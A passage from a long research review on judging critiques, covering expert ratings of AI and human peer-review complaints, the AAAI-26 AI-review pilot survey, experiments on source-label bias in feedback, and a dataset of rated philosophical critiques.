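| Hesitant | This function may count blanks when it divides. | This loop may stop before the last rating. |
| Plain | This function counts blanks when it divides. | This loop stops before the last rating. |
| Confident | This function certainly counts blanks when it divides. | This loop certainly stops before the last rating. |
| Harsh | This sloppy function counts blanks when it divides. | This sloppy loop stops before the last rating. |

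Each rater would see one randomly chosen version of a complaint. The versions should be about equally long and give the same evidence. The harsh version should not exaggerate the consequences, because that would change the claim about severity. Raters should answer "Does the program have this flaw?" rather than "Is this complaint correct?", since a complaint that a loop *may* stop early is arguably correct even if the loop never does. A separate question about helpfulness would show whether raters reward a tone even when it doesn't change their view of the facts.

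Confident wording would be misleading raters if it made them accept more of the false complaints. If they also accepted more of the real ones, they would be more credulous but no better at telling the two apart. The researchers would need about 390 independent ratings of false complaints in each of the two tones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 50%. They would need more if each rater judged many complaints, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

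The same experiment could test whether calibration corrects the bias. Raters would judge a series of complaints from one named critic, which would sound sure either every time or only when it was usually right. Half the raters would learn after each complaint whether the flaw was real. If Tenney's findings carry over to critiques, the critic that always sounds sure should lose its advantage among these raters and keep it among the others. Letting some raters run the code would show whether being able to check is enough, or whether people check too rarely to notice that a confident critic is wrong.

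## Scientists rate single complaints for correctness, significance and evidence, 2026

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues published a study that split reviews of scientific papers into individual complaints, which avoids some of the problems with overall ratings. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 complaints about 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Earlier work had mostly checked whether AI and human reviewers gave papers similar scores or recommendations. Such comparisons can't show whether the criticisms are useful, as the team notes in its summary, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*.

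The complaints came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. These were leading models when the study began, but newer ones have since appeared. Each model could read the manuscript, its supplementary files and its code, run programs and search the web. The human reviewers and the models reviewed the same early version of each paper.

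The scientists rated complaints about papers in their own fields. For 908 of the complaints, two scientists gave independent ratings, which brought the total to 3,868 sets of ratings. The 469 hours work out to about seven minutes per set, including the time spent reading the paper.

### Three questions in a fixed order

The scientist first decided whether the main point of the complaint was correct and clearly stated. The standard was strict: any slight doubt about any part of the main point made the complaint "Not Correct". Only correct complaints got a rating for significance, or severity:

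- Significant (2 points): insightful and helpful for improving the paper.
- Marginally significant (1 point): not directly helpful but worth keeping in the review, such as a typo.
- Not significant (0 points): so minor that the review would be better without it.

If the complaint was at least marginally significant, the scientist then decided whether the critic had supported it with enough evidence or reasoning.

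In the shop example, the false complaint about the loop would be rated incorrect, and the rater would stop there. The complaint about the variable name would be rated correct but score 0 or 1 for significance. The complaint about the division would pass on correctness and significance, and probably on evidence too, because it explains why the average comes out too low.

An overall rating lets a rater give a false complaint some credit because the flaw would be serious if it existed, or because the critic quotes a lot of text to support it. Asking about correctness, significance and evidence in that order prevents this.

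The order also meant that nobody rated the severity or evidence of complaints judged false. A false claim that the main result is wrong therefore counts the same as a false claim that a label is missing, and the data can't show whether false complaints with impressive quotations were more likely to pass the first question.

A complaint marked "Not Correct" may still describe a real flaw. One scientist agreed with a complaint by Claude but marked it incorrect because the paper it cited as evidence had appeared two years after the manuscript. Scientists may also mark a complaint "Correct" without checking it. A scientist commenting on three complaints about another paper wrote that they were not an expert in the analysis but that the critique seemed reasonable. Kim and colleagues list these three complaints among those judged correct.

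### Agreement on correctness and on severity

| Question | Complaints rated by both scientists | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Scientists agreed least on severity. The percentages exaggerate the difference because this question had three possible answers instead of two, but AC1, which adjusts for this, is also lowest for severity. Kappa is lowest for evidence instead, because scientists rarely called the evidence insufficient.

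In the published counts, both scientists considered 743 complaints correct. They agreed on the significance of 445 of these and disagreed on 298. In 105 of the 298 disagreements, one scientist would have left the complaint out of the review and the other would have kept it. In the other 193, one called the complaint significant and the other called it marginally significant.

If the scale had offered only "keep" and "remove", agreement would have been about 86%, the same as for correctness. But among the 583 complaints that both scientists would have kept, they agreed only 67% of the time on whether the complaint was significant or marginal. The study's main result depends on this distinction, because only complaints rated "significant" can pass all three tests.

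The high agreement on correctness comes mostly from complaints that neither scientist doubted:

| Written by | Both "correct" | Split | Both "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 470 | 87 | 11 |
| AI reviewers | 273 | 42 | 25 |
| All | 743 | 129 | 36 |

Both scientists rejected only 11 of the 98 human complaints that at least one of them rejected. For AI complaints, they both rejected 25 of 67. Kappa is therefore 0.12 for human complaints and 0.47 for AI ones, even though percent agreement is similar (84.7% and 87.6%).

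One likely reason is that many AI errors are easy to confirm. For example, Claude complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, and a scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction. Human reviewers often ask questions or make suggestions instead. One reviewer asked whether the authors would advise using a different method from quantum chemistry, and it isn't clear how such a question could be incorrect.

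These counts also suggest that average scores understate how often AI reviewers make clear mistakes. Scientists marked AI complaints incorrect in 13.5% of individual ratings, compared with 9.6% for human complaints. But both scientists marked 7.4% of the AI complaints incorrect, and only 1.9% of the human ones.

Kim and colleagues pooled the two scientists' ratings and did not ask anyone to settle disagreements, so a complaint on which the scientists split in effect counts as half correct. The papers had no planted flaws, so the study measures how often experts accept a complaint, which may differ from how often it is true.

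### How the reviewers scored

After rating the complaints about a paper, each scientist chose the best and worst of its human reviews. These served as benchmarks for the AI reviews. The table gives averages in which every paper counts equally:

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
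| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

To pass all three tests, a complaint had to be correct, fully significant and supported by sufficient evidence. GPT-5.2 made more incorrect complaints than the top-rated humans, but its correct ones were more significant. On papers that both reviewed, the share of complaints passing all three tests was 11.6 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2 than for the top-rated humans (95% interval 3.0 to 20.3). Claude and Gemini did not differ clearly from the top-rated humans on this measure, but all three models scored higher than the lowest-rated humans.

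The significance question accounts for most of GPT-5.2's lead. Counting every rating equally, the top-rated humans received 1,139 ratings, of which 1,066 were "correct", 570 were also "significant", and 544 passed all three tests. GPT-5.2 received 442 ratings, of which 384 were "correct", 260 were also "significant", and 259 passed all three. Without the evidence question, its lead would fall only from 10.8 to 8.8 percentage points.

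The result therefore depends mainly on the distinction scientists found hardest to agree on. Random disagreement wouldn't create a lead, because it would affect both sides. But a lead could appear if scientists shared a tendency to rate a complaint as more important when the critic presented it as important.

The scientists also judged whole reviews. In 109 judgements, they said GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the best human review 48.6% of the time, and the other two models' reviews did so 30% to 32% of the time. Kim and colleagues see these results as consistent with the ratings of single complaints because both rank the models in the same order. However, a larger share of GPT-5.2's complaints than of the best human's passed the tests, while the scientists preferred the best human's whole review to GPT-5.2's slightly more than half the time.

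The number of useful complaints may explain this. A top-rated human review contained about five complaints that passed all three tests, compared with about 2.4 in a GPT-5.2 review. An author who wants to know everything wrong with a paper could reasonably prefer the human review even if it contains more trivia.

However, some of the human reviews that scientists rated lowest must have been long lists of weak complaints, so scientists did not simply favor reviews with more complaints. In the lowest-rated human reviews, 36.2% of complaints passed all three tests when every paper counts equally, but only 29.3% did when every complaint counts equally, which gives long reviews more weight.

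### How much should a false complaint cost?

When reviewers are scored by the share of their complaints that pass all three tests, a false complaint lowers the score no more than a trivial one. This is hard to defend, because authors can fix a typo in seconds but may need hours to rebut a false accusation, and an editor who believes the accusation may reject the paper. OpenAI's formula for its code reviewer, by contrast, subtracts a separate penalty for false alarms.

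Kim and colleagues don't calculate how such a cost would change their ranking, but their averages make it possible. Suppose a complaint that passes all three tests is worth 1, a false complaint costs c, and any other complaint is worth nothing. The average value of a complaint is then

- GPT-5.2: 0.600 − 0.138c
- Top-rated human: 0.482 − 0.077c

GPT-5.2 and the human score equally when a false complaint does about 1.9 times as much harm as a good one does good (c = 0.118/0.061). If the harm equals the good, GPT-5.2 is ahead, with 0.46 against 0.41. If the harm is three times the good, the human is ahead, with 0.25 against 0.19.

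The break-even point is much lower for the other models, at about 0.6 for Claude and 0.2 for Gemini. Their small leads over the top-rated humans would disappear even if the harm from a false complaint were smaller than the benefit of a good one.

These figures are rough. If every complaint counts equally, rather than every paper, GPT-5.2's break-even point falls to about 1.6. The gap in correctness is also uncertain (p = 0.046). If the true gap were 12 points instead of 6, with the same lead in good complaints, the break-even point would be about 1. If the gap were close to zero, almost no realistic penalty for incorrect complaints would change the order.

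The calculation also concerns the average complaint, not the whole review. The top-rated human reviews contained twice as many good complaints as GPT-5.2's and only slightly more false ones. Based on these totals, the human reviews would be more valuable unless a false complaint did about 19 times as much harm as a good one did good. This ignores the time it takes to read weak complaints, which were about four times as common in the human reviews.

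Kim and colleagues simulated panels of three reviewers to study this burden. Three humans produced 25.8 complaints per paper, of which 14.6 failed at least one test. Replacing one human with an AI model reduced these numbers to 21.4 and 11.5. Both panels produced 3.9 complaints per paper that passed every test and came from only one reviewer. With three AI models, that number fell to 1.8, because the models often made the same complaints.

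This measure is unfair to the all-AI panel because it gives no credit for a good complaint that two models raise, even though the authors still receive it. But it does highlight a limitation of rating complaints one at a time, which is that the second and third copies of a complaint get the same marks as the first.

### Five selected complaints against a full review

The AI reviewers had instructions to make between zero and five complaints, put the most significant first and leave out minor and cosmetic issues. The human reviewers had no such limit. They averaged 8.8 complaints per review, including typos and small requests, and one review contained 72.

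The study therefore compares a model's selected complaints with all of a human reviewer's complaints. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the models and say that averaging within each paper removes the imbalance. Averaging stops long reviews from dominating the results, but a human reviewer's eighth complaint still lowers that reviewer's average if it is about a typo. Comparing each model's complaints with the five that the human reviewer considered most important would have been fairer.

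A later test suggests that the limit on complaints per paper may not matter much. When the researchers raised it from 5 to 15 for the newer GPT-5.4, the model went from 3.6 complaints per paper to 7.4, and the share meeting all three criteria went from 94% to 95%. However, an AI model rated the complaints in this test, and it seems to have been lenient. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's complaints on nearly the same set of papers, whereas the scientists passed 60% in the main study.

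The format may also have helped the models. Each of their complaints had a title, a main point and a series of quotations from the paper, its code or other sources, and the instructions called for a comment of five to seven sentences on every quotation. A human complaint was usually a single paragraph. In the NeurIPS trial, padding alone made reviews seem better substantiated, so some of the models' advantage on evidence could come from the length of their complaints. But some scientists disliked the length, and one objected to six paragraphs about biological effects in a review of a paper on MRI technology.

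The rating sheet labeled the AI reviews "AI Reviewer 1", "AI Reviewer 2" and "AI Reviewer 3", and their format would have revealed that they were by AI even without the labels. Knowing this could have led scientists to rate them higher or lower. One scientist was impressed that a model had read the code, which the scientist rarely had time to do, while another dismissed a model as "a badly trained AI platform". Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because the sheet didn't name them.

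A scientist who had just approved most of one human reviewer's complaints was likely to name that reviewer the best. This selection raised the top-rated humans' scores, which put the models at a disadvantage in that comparison and makes GPT-5.2's lead more impressive. It also lowered the lowest-rated humans' scores, making them easier to beat than a typical reviewer.

The models may also have had an unfair advantage from seeing the papers and their human reviews in training. All of these had been published by October 2025. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites, but they couldn't remove what the models had already learned. One scientist noticed that Claude had cited the published version of the paper it was reviewing.

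The scientists had no training or practice session before they started rating. Rating a few of the same complaints and discussing their differences might have given them a more consistent idea of what counts as significant, but it could also have taught them all the same bias.

### Minor issues presented as major ones

Scientists could add comments to their ratings, and 392 of the comments described a specific strength or weakness of an AI reviewer. Of the 260 about weaknesses, almost half concern exaggerated severity:

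| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Treats accepted practice in the field as a flaw | 54 |
| Too harsh, outside the paper's scope or unrealistic | 46 |
| Trivial | 16 |
| Exaggerates small inconsistencies in the code or text | 9 |

By comparison, 37 comments were about a model claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it.

Many of the exaggerated complaints were factually correct. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce its analysis. A scientist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Claude called the models in an ecology paper weak because the factors of interest explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. A scientist considered 36% impressive for ecology. GPT-5.2 also forcefully criticized what seemed to be only a typo in a figure caption.

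These comments seem to conflict with the ratings. Scientists considered 16% of the top-rated humans' correct complaints not significant, compared with 8% of GPT-5.2's.

The two findings are compatible because the scientists rated how much an issue mattered, not how much the critic claimed it mattered. A human reviewer who lists a typo under minor corrections has raised a trivial issue without exaggerating it. A model that describes a small omission as a threat to the paper's validity has exaggerated, even if the omission is worth fixing. The models may have exaggerated partly because they were told that each complaint should point out a major issue.

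The form also left it unclear how to rate an exaggerated complaint. A scientist could mark it incorrect because the main point overstates the problem, or correct because the problem exists, but only marginally significant. Kim and colleagues name an overly critical stance as one of three weaknesses behind most of the incorrect AI complaints, so at least some scientists seem to have marked exaggerated complaints incorrect. The correctness scores therefore partly measure the critic's severity. Asking raters how serious the flaw was and how serious the critic made it sound would have measured exaggeration directly.

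The comments can't show that AI reviewers exaggerate more than people do, because commenting was optional and the researchers sorted only the comments about AI reviewers into strengths and weaknesses. The survey also included a question about what each AI reviewer had noticed that others had missed, but no such question about the human reviewers.

Some of the models' most severe complaints were justified. A paper on a wireless health monitor reported up to 800 measurements per second. Gemini read the code and found a half-second delay between measurements, which would limit the device to about two per second. Both scientists who rated this complaint passed it on all three questions, and one commented that if the code was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

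### Can AI models replace the scientists?

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues tested AI models as raters on the 908 complaints that two scientists had rated. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second scientist did (85.8%). On significance, the three models tested agreed with the first scientist 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the second scientist.

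The models agreed with each other much more than the scientists did. For significance, AC1 was 0.83 to 0.88 between pairs of models and 0.44 between scientists. Adding AI raters would therefore provide few independent opinions.

GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 complaints that both scientists had rejected. Kim and colleagues attribute this to precise, confident technical language. They also argue that GPT-5.4 was more lenient towards AI reviewers, because models had written 10 of the 13. But models had written 25 of the 36 rejected complaints, so about 9 of the 13 would be expected to come from models if GPT-5.4 accepted human and AI complaints at the same rate.

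The evidence that GPT-5.4 was stricter with human complaints is also weak. Among complaints that both scientists had accepted, it rejected 29 of 470 from humans (6.2%) and 12 of 273 from AI (4.4%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Confident technical wording may still have caused errors in its judgments of individual complaints.

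## Authors and reviewers rate AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference

Expert ratings of individual complaints are slow to collect. A survey of people who are already reading the reviews can cover far more papers, but it usually captures only their impression of each review as a whole.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on researchers' own papers, and the researchers rated its feedback as more helpful than some human reviews. GPT-4's comments also overlapped with human reviews about as much as a second human reviewer's did, according to *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026). Kim and colleagues later found similar overlap with newer models. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human review, and another human raised 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points resembled nothing in the human reviews.

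AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tried AI reviewing on a much larger scale. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside its human reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this the largest deployment to date.

### The pilot and its survey

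The AI reviewer used OpenAI's GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages, covering the main argument, presentation, experiments, technical correctness and significance. It could run code and search for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. It was instructed not to give a score or recommend a decision.

The team that ran the pilot published the survey results in April 2026. The survey drew 5,834 responses from authors and members of the program committee, a group that includes the reviewers and the people who oversee them. Respondents marked how far they agreed with statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table shows how much higher the average was for AI reviews than for human ones:

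| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | 0.61 |
| It was thorough | 0.48 |
| It overemphasized minor issues | 0.38 |
| It made technical errors | 0.22 |
| It gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 |

Respondents thought AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also more likely to make technical errors themselves. Both can be true if AI reviews make more technical complaints overall, as happened with critiques of code at OpenAI. The survey didn't count or check complaints, so its results don't show what share were false. The scores of 0.67 and 0.22 measure how strongly people agreed with a statement, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give that share either.

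Length may partly explain the higher score for thoroughness, since padding alone raised coverage ratings by a larger amount in the NeurIPS trial. However, the AAAI respondents also complained about length, so they could consider a review thorough and still wish it were shorter.

An AI model sorted the written comments into themes. The most common criticism was that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. The next most common were nitpicking and excessive length, which made more work for authors and other reviewers. One author thought the AI review raised almost all the necessary concerns but sometimes read like an exhaustive checklist that didn't single out the most important issues.

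Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful. The other 46.1% weren't necessarily critical, since the scale had a neutral midpoint. Among committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. This figure doesn't show whether their evaluations improved, because a member who believed a false complaint would have given the same answer as one who learned about a real flaw.

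### Who responded

The survey was optional, anonymous and unpaid, and had no bearing on decisions about papers, according to the notice to participants, University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025). The responses covered at most about a quarter of the papers. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond, but those opinions could have been good or bad, so it isn't clear which way this skewed the results.

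The questionnaire also asked whether respondents had expected AI reviews to be useful. Comparing optimists' ratings with skeptics' could show how much prior attitudes affected the ratings, but it wouldn't show what people who didn't answer the survey thought.

In the notice, the team also promised not to collect names, email addresses or IP addresses, so it may have been unable to tell when several responses came from one person. It treated responses as independent in its significance tests, which overstates the certainty of the results if many people rated more than one review.

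Pooling the ratings of authors and committee members can also create a misleading difference between AI and human reviews. Suppose authors give every review a 1 and committee members give every review a 0. If authors provide 80% of the ratings of AI reviews but only 50% of the ratings of human reviews, AI reviews average 0.8 and human reviews 0.5, even though neither group rated them differently. The team also compared the reviews within each group, which avoids this problem, and found that authors favored AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

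### A test with planted errors

The same team tested its AI reviewer on papers with planted errors, which provides a partial check on respondents' impressions. An AI model edited 120 papers from the previous year's conference to create 783 versions, each with one new error. The full system caught 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5 with a single prompt.

The system caught 76.4% of errors in technical correctness but only 44.8% of errors concerning a paper's significance, which fits respondents' most common criticism. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53.2% of the significance errors, so the final review left out some that the system had already found.

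This test is evidence that the AI reviewer can find technical errors, but not that it finds more than people do, because no human reviewed the edited papers. The team also didn't count false complaints. Some of the planted errors were too minor to matter. Two people inspected 35 planted errors and agreed that only 22 deserved a mention in a review.

The team checked for invented references, a familiar fault of AI-written text. It ran 1,356 citations from 100 reviews through a detection tool and examined the ten that were flagged. All ten referred to real works, although one named the wrong venue. This does not show that the criticisms supported by those citations were correct.

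### Reviews without a verdict

Only the human reviews came with a score and a recommendation. Goldberg and colleagues found at NeurIPS that authors tend to prefer favorable reviews, so disappointment with low scores may have lowered the ratings of human reviews only, though the survey did not show this.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large. The NeurIPS authors rated favorable reviews 1.28 points higher than unfavorable ones on substantiation, also on a scale from −2 to 2. Suppose authors would rate a review without a verdict halfway between the two, and three-quarters of the human reviews are unfavorable. Verdicts would then lower authors' average rating of human reviews by

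0.75 × 0.64 − 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.32 points.

That is about half of the AI reviews' overall lead in finding technical errors.

Authors favored AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, as the hypothesis predicts, but there are other possible reasons. Authors may welcome extra advice on revising a paper, while for committee members an extra review is mostly more to read. Authors also didn't have to answer the AI review point by point, as the researcher Heng Li notes in a blog post, *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). Li worries less about AI reviews as optional second opinions than about having to rebut every item on a long list. We can't tell from the survey how authors would have felt about the same AI reviews if they had been required to respond.

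A first test of the hypothesis would be to compare how authors of accepted and rejected papers rated the reviews. The appendix to the team's results describes separate comparisons for authors and committee members, but not for accepted and rejected papers. A more precise test would use each human reviewer's recommendation. If verdicts explain much of authors' preference, the AI reviews' lead should be much larger over human reviews that recommended rejection than over those that recommended acceptance.

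### Identical feedback with different labels

Respondents also knew which review was the AI's. To measure how much this knowledge affects ratings, researchers give people the same feedback and vary only who supposedly wrote it. Most of these experiments use feedback to students, which resembles a critique but usually also includes praise and advice.

In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (Yu, 2026), 52 advanced learners of Chinese read an essay and an AI model's comments on it. Half were told that an AI system had written the comments, and half that an experienced teacher had. Both groups read the same comments, so any difference in ratings beyond chance would be due to the label.

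In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) had 148 people complete a programming tutorial and receive comments on their own code. An AI model wrote all the comments, which varied with the code, but some participants were told that a human teaching assistant had written them. This group and one of the groups told that the comments came from AI both waited 60 seconds for feedback, so the delay couldn't explain a difference between them.

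The table gives ratings out of 5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| Rating | Human label | AI label | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Yu) | 4.17 | 3.84 | 0.46 |
| Utility (Yu) | 4.39 | 4.29 | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness (Morris and Maes) | 4.44 | 4.21 | about 0.34, estimated from the p-value |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but both experiments were too small to rule out a modest bias. With about 26 people per group, Yu had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was around 0.8. For the same chance of detecting a d of 0.3, the experiment would have needed about 175 people per group.

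The 4.44 helpfulness score excludes 23 of the 50 people who were told that a human wrote their feedback, because they didn't believe it. Excluding them is another weakness, since people may have been more willing to believe in a human author if they liked the feedback. In that case, the exclusion would exaggerate the label's effect.

How people rate feedback may also differ from how they use it. Yu's students replaced more words and phrases in the essay when they thought the comments came from AI (11.0 replacements on average, compared with 7.6, d = 0.70). This was the only one of four kinds of revision that differed significantly, and making more changes doesn't necessarily improve an essay. Still, the result suggests that people don't necessarily ignore feedback they rate slightly lower.

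A larger study, *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), found clearer evidence of bias. In it, 472 students evaluated feedback before and after learning whether a human or an AI model had written it. After the disclosure, students rated the AI feedback lower, and their preference for human feedback increased. One drawback is that students who rate the same text twice can easily guess what the researchers are testing.

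*Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026) compared ratings from 472 students with experts' assessments of the same feedback. The experts judged AI and human feedback to be comparable in quality. Students' ratings depended largely on how credible they considered the provider, and less on the feedback's quality.

People who don't know the source may guess it, and their guesses are hard to interpret. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated AI feedback as fairer and more useful when they thought a person had written it. This belief may have raised their ratings, or they may have assumed that good feedback came from a person. Independent coding showed no significant difference in quality between the messages they attributed to different sources, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

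Labeling a comment as human-written may raise its ratings more than labeling it as AI-written lowers them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on judging fallacies, reports an average evaluation of 3.91 for comments with a human label, 3.15 for those with an AI label and 3.11 for those with no label. If this applies to peer review, removing the AI label would do little to raise the ratings of AI reviews, while removing the human label would lower the ratings of human reviews.

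The bias may also be stronger for personal feedback than for technical criticism. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 employees to imagine receiving a performance review from their manager. The text was always the same, but people reacted less favorably when the manager had supposedly written it entirely with AI. Reactions were similar for a fully human review and one the manager had supposedly written and then refined with AI. The outcomes included motivation and the relationship with the manager, which matter less when a stranger reviews a paper.

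The direction of the bias varies between studies. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) had one human tutor teach 27 programming students twice, once as a human and once posing as an AI. The students' ratings did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Vu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which people considered the provider more trustworthy when the feedback had an AI label.

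These experiments suggest that the label lowered the AAAI reviews' ratings on favorable statements by a few tenths of a point at most, so their lead might have been somewhat larger if raters hadn't known the source. The label may also have contributed to their bad ratings. People who expect AI models to make things up may be quicker to agree that an AI review contains technical errors, and the 0.22-point difference on that statement is small enough for this expectation to explain it. But low expectations can also make an AI review seem impressive. One author wrote that the review's level of detail exceeded their initial expectations for automated reviewing.

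Some comparisons avoid the problem by hiding the source of each review from the raters. King and Worthington describe one covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated the AI reviews above the human reviews on five of seven criteria. In another comparison, covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In King and Worthington's own experiments, AI reviews did better on every measure, even against unusually good human reviews.

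Li objects that King and Worthington relied partly on ChatGPT as a judge, and that the former editors they consulted had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would. Li also cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

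## Rating critiques of philosophical arguments, where no answer key exists

A programmer can check a complaint about code by running the program, and a scientist can look up whether a paper corrected a known bias, but nobody can check an objection to a moral theory in either way. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of such objections in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual if it has no answer to look up and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this definition, as do many questions about the risks of AI.

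The paper, dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026, covers 951 critiques of 442 texts that each take a position. AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, and Emery Cooper gave 946 of those. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

The project's premise is that people can judge an argument more reliably than the conclusion it supports. Take utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Some object that it gives strange results when well-being is infinite, others that people's moral intuitions depend on more than consequences. A utilitarian and a critic could agree that the objection about infinity is hard to answer but fairly peripheral, and that the one about intuitions is central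 but easier to resist.

### The seven scores

Raters gave every critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | Question | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much does the position depend on the claims under attack? | Not at all | It collapses without them |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | Not at all | Completely |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? | None of it | All of it |
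| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what it means? | Hardly | Yes |
| Dead weight | How much of the text does no critical work? | None of it | All of it |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one issue? | No | Yes |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense | It refutes the position and is otherwise good |

Centrality resembles severity, but the rubric defines it more precisely. Suppose that, under some position, X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either one would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3.

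If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1, and the product of strength and centrality is 1/3. If it also attacks Y but fails, centrality rises to 1, because Z would have no support without X and Y. Strength falls to 1/3, so the product is still 1/3. The product is meant to measure how far the critique refutes the whole position. A reader who fully believed the position before reading a critique with a product of p should afterwards give the position a probability of 1 − p.

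Failed arguments therefore don't lower the product. A critique that is 90% wrong but contains one good argument should get the same product as the good argument alone. Its correctness score will be lower, and probably its overall score too, since that starts from the product and is then adjusted for errors, clarity, insight and irrelevant text. The scientists, by contrast, rated complaints one at a time, so each false complaint counted separately.

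Raters also had instructions to ignore confident wording when scoring strength. "X is wrong for these reasons" and "X may be wrong for these reasons" should get the same score if the reasons are the same. An appeal to authority, such as pointing out that most philosophers reject a view, should add nothing to the score. These rules address the bias towards assertive text but can't guarantee that raters will overcome it.

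### Four raters on approval voting

One position is a defense of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly on the grounds that voters can express their honest preferences without thinking strategically. The critique gives a counterexample in which Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B would seem the most honest choice, but if she is sure that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A. She therefore still has to think strategically.

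| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden seem to disagree about both centrality and strength, but multiplying each rater's two scores gives almost the same result. They may have had different ideas of what the critique was attacking. If its target is the claim that approval voting is a compelling system, the critique slightly weakens a central claim. If its target is the narrower claim that voters needn't be strategic, the critique nearly refutes a less important claim.

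This ambiguity is very common because critiques seldom state exactly which claims they attack. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to settle disagreements about centrality or strength separately, and they use only the product of the two scores when comparing AI models' ratings with people's. They kept both scores on the form because the distinction helped raters think and understand one another's ratings.

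The product doesn't remove every disagreement. Oesterheld scored the critique lower than Cooper on both items, so his lower product isn't due to dividing the same judgment differently between the two items. Cooper's product is 1.6 times Oesterheld's, and the highest strength score is 1.7 times the lowest, so the relative gap is almost as large. The products look closer together partly because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a smaller number. The overall scores agree better, ranging from 0.27 to 0.35, because Oesterheld's is well above his product. The paper doesn't state whether the raters had discussed this critique before scoring it.

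### A short critique that looks right

Another position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, or in other words that he ought to.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

Many philosophers think it is impossible to derive an "ought" from an "is", a principle known as Hume's law. Brown explains in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that an ingenious argument by the philosopher A. N. Prior seems to refute this principle, even though it seems obviously true.

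One critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is that the conclusion follows from the premises, but Premise 1 already contains an "ought". All three raters gave this short critique 1 for both centrality and clarity, but their overall scores were 0, 0 and 0.05.

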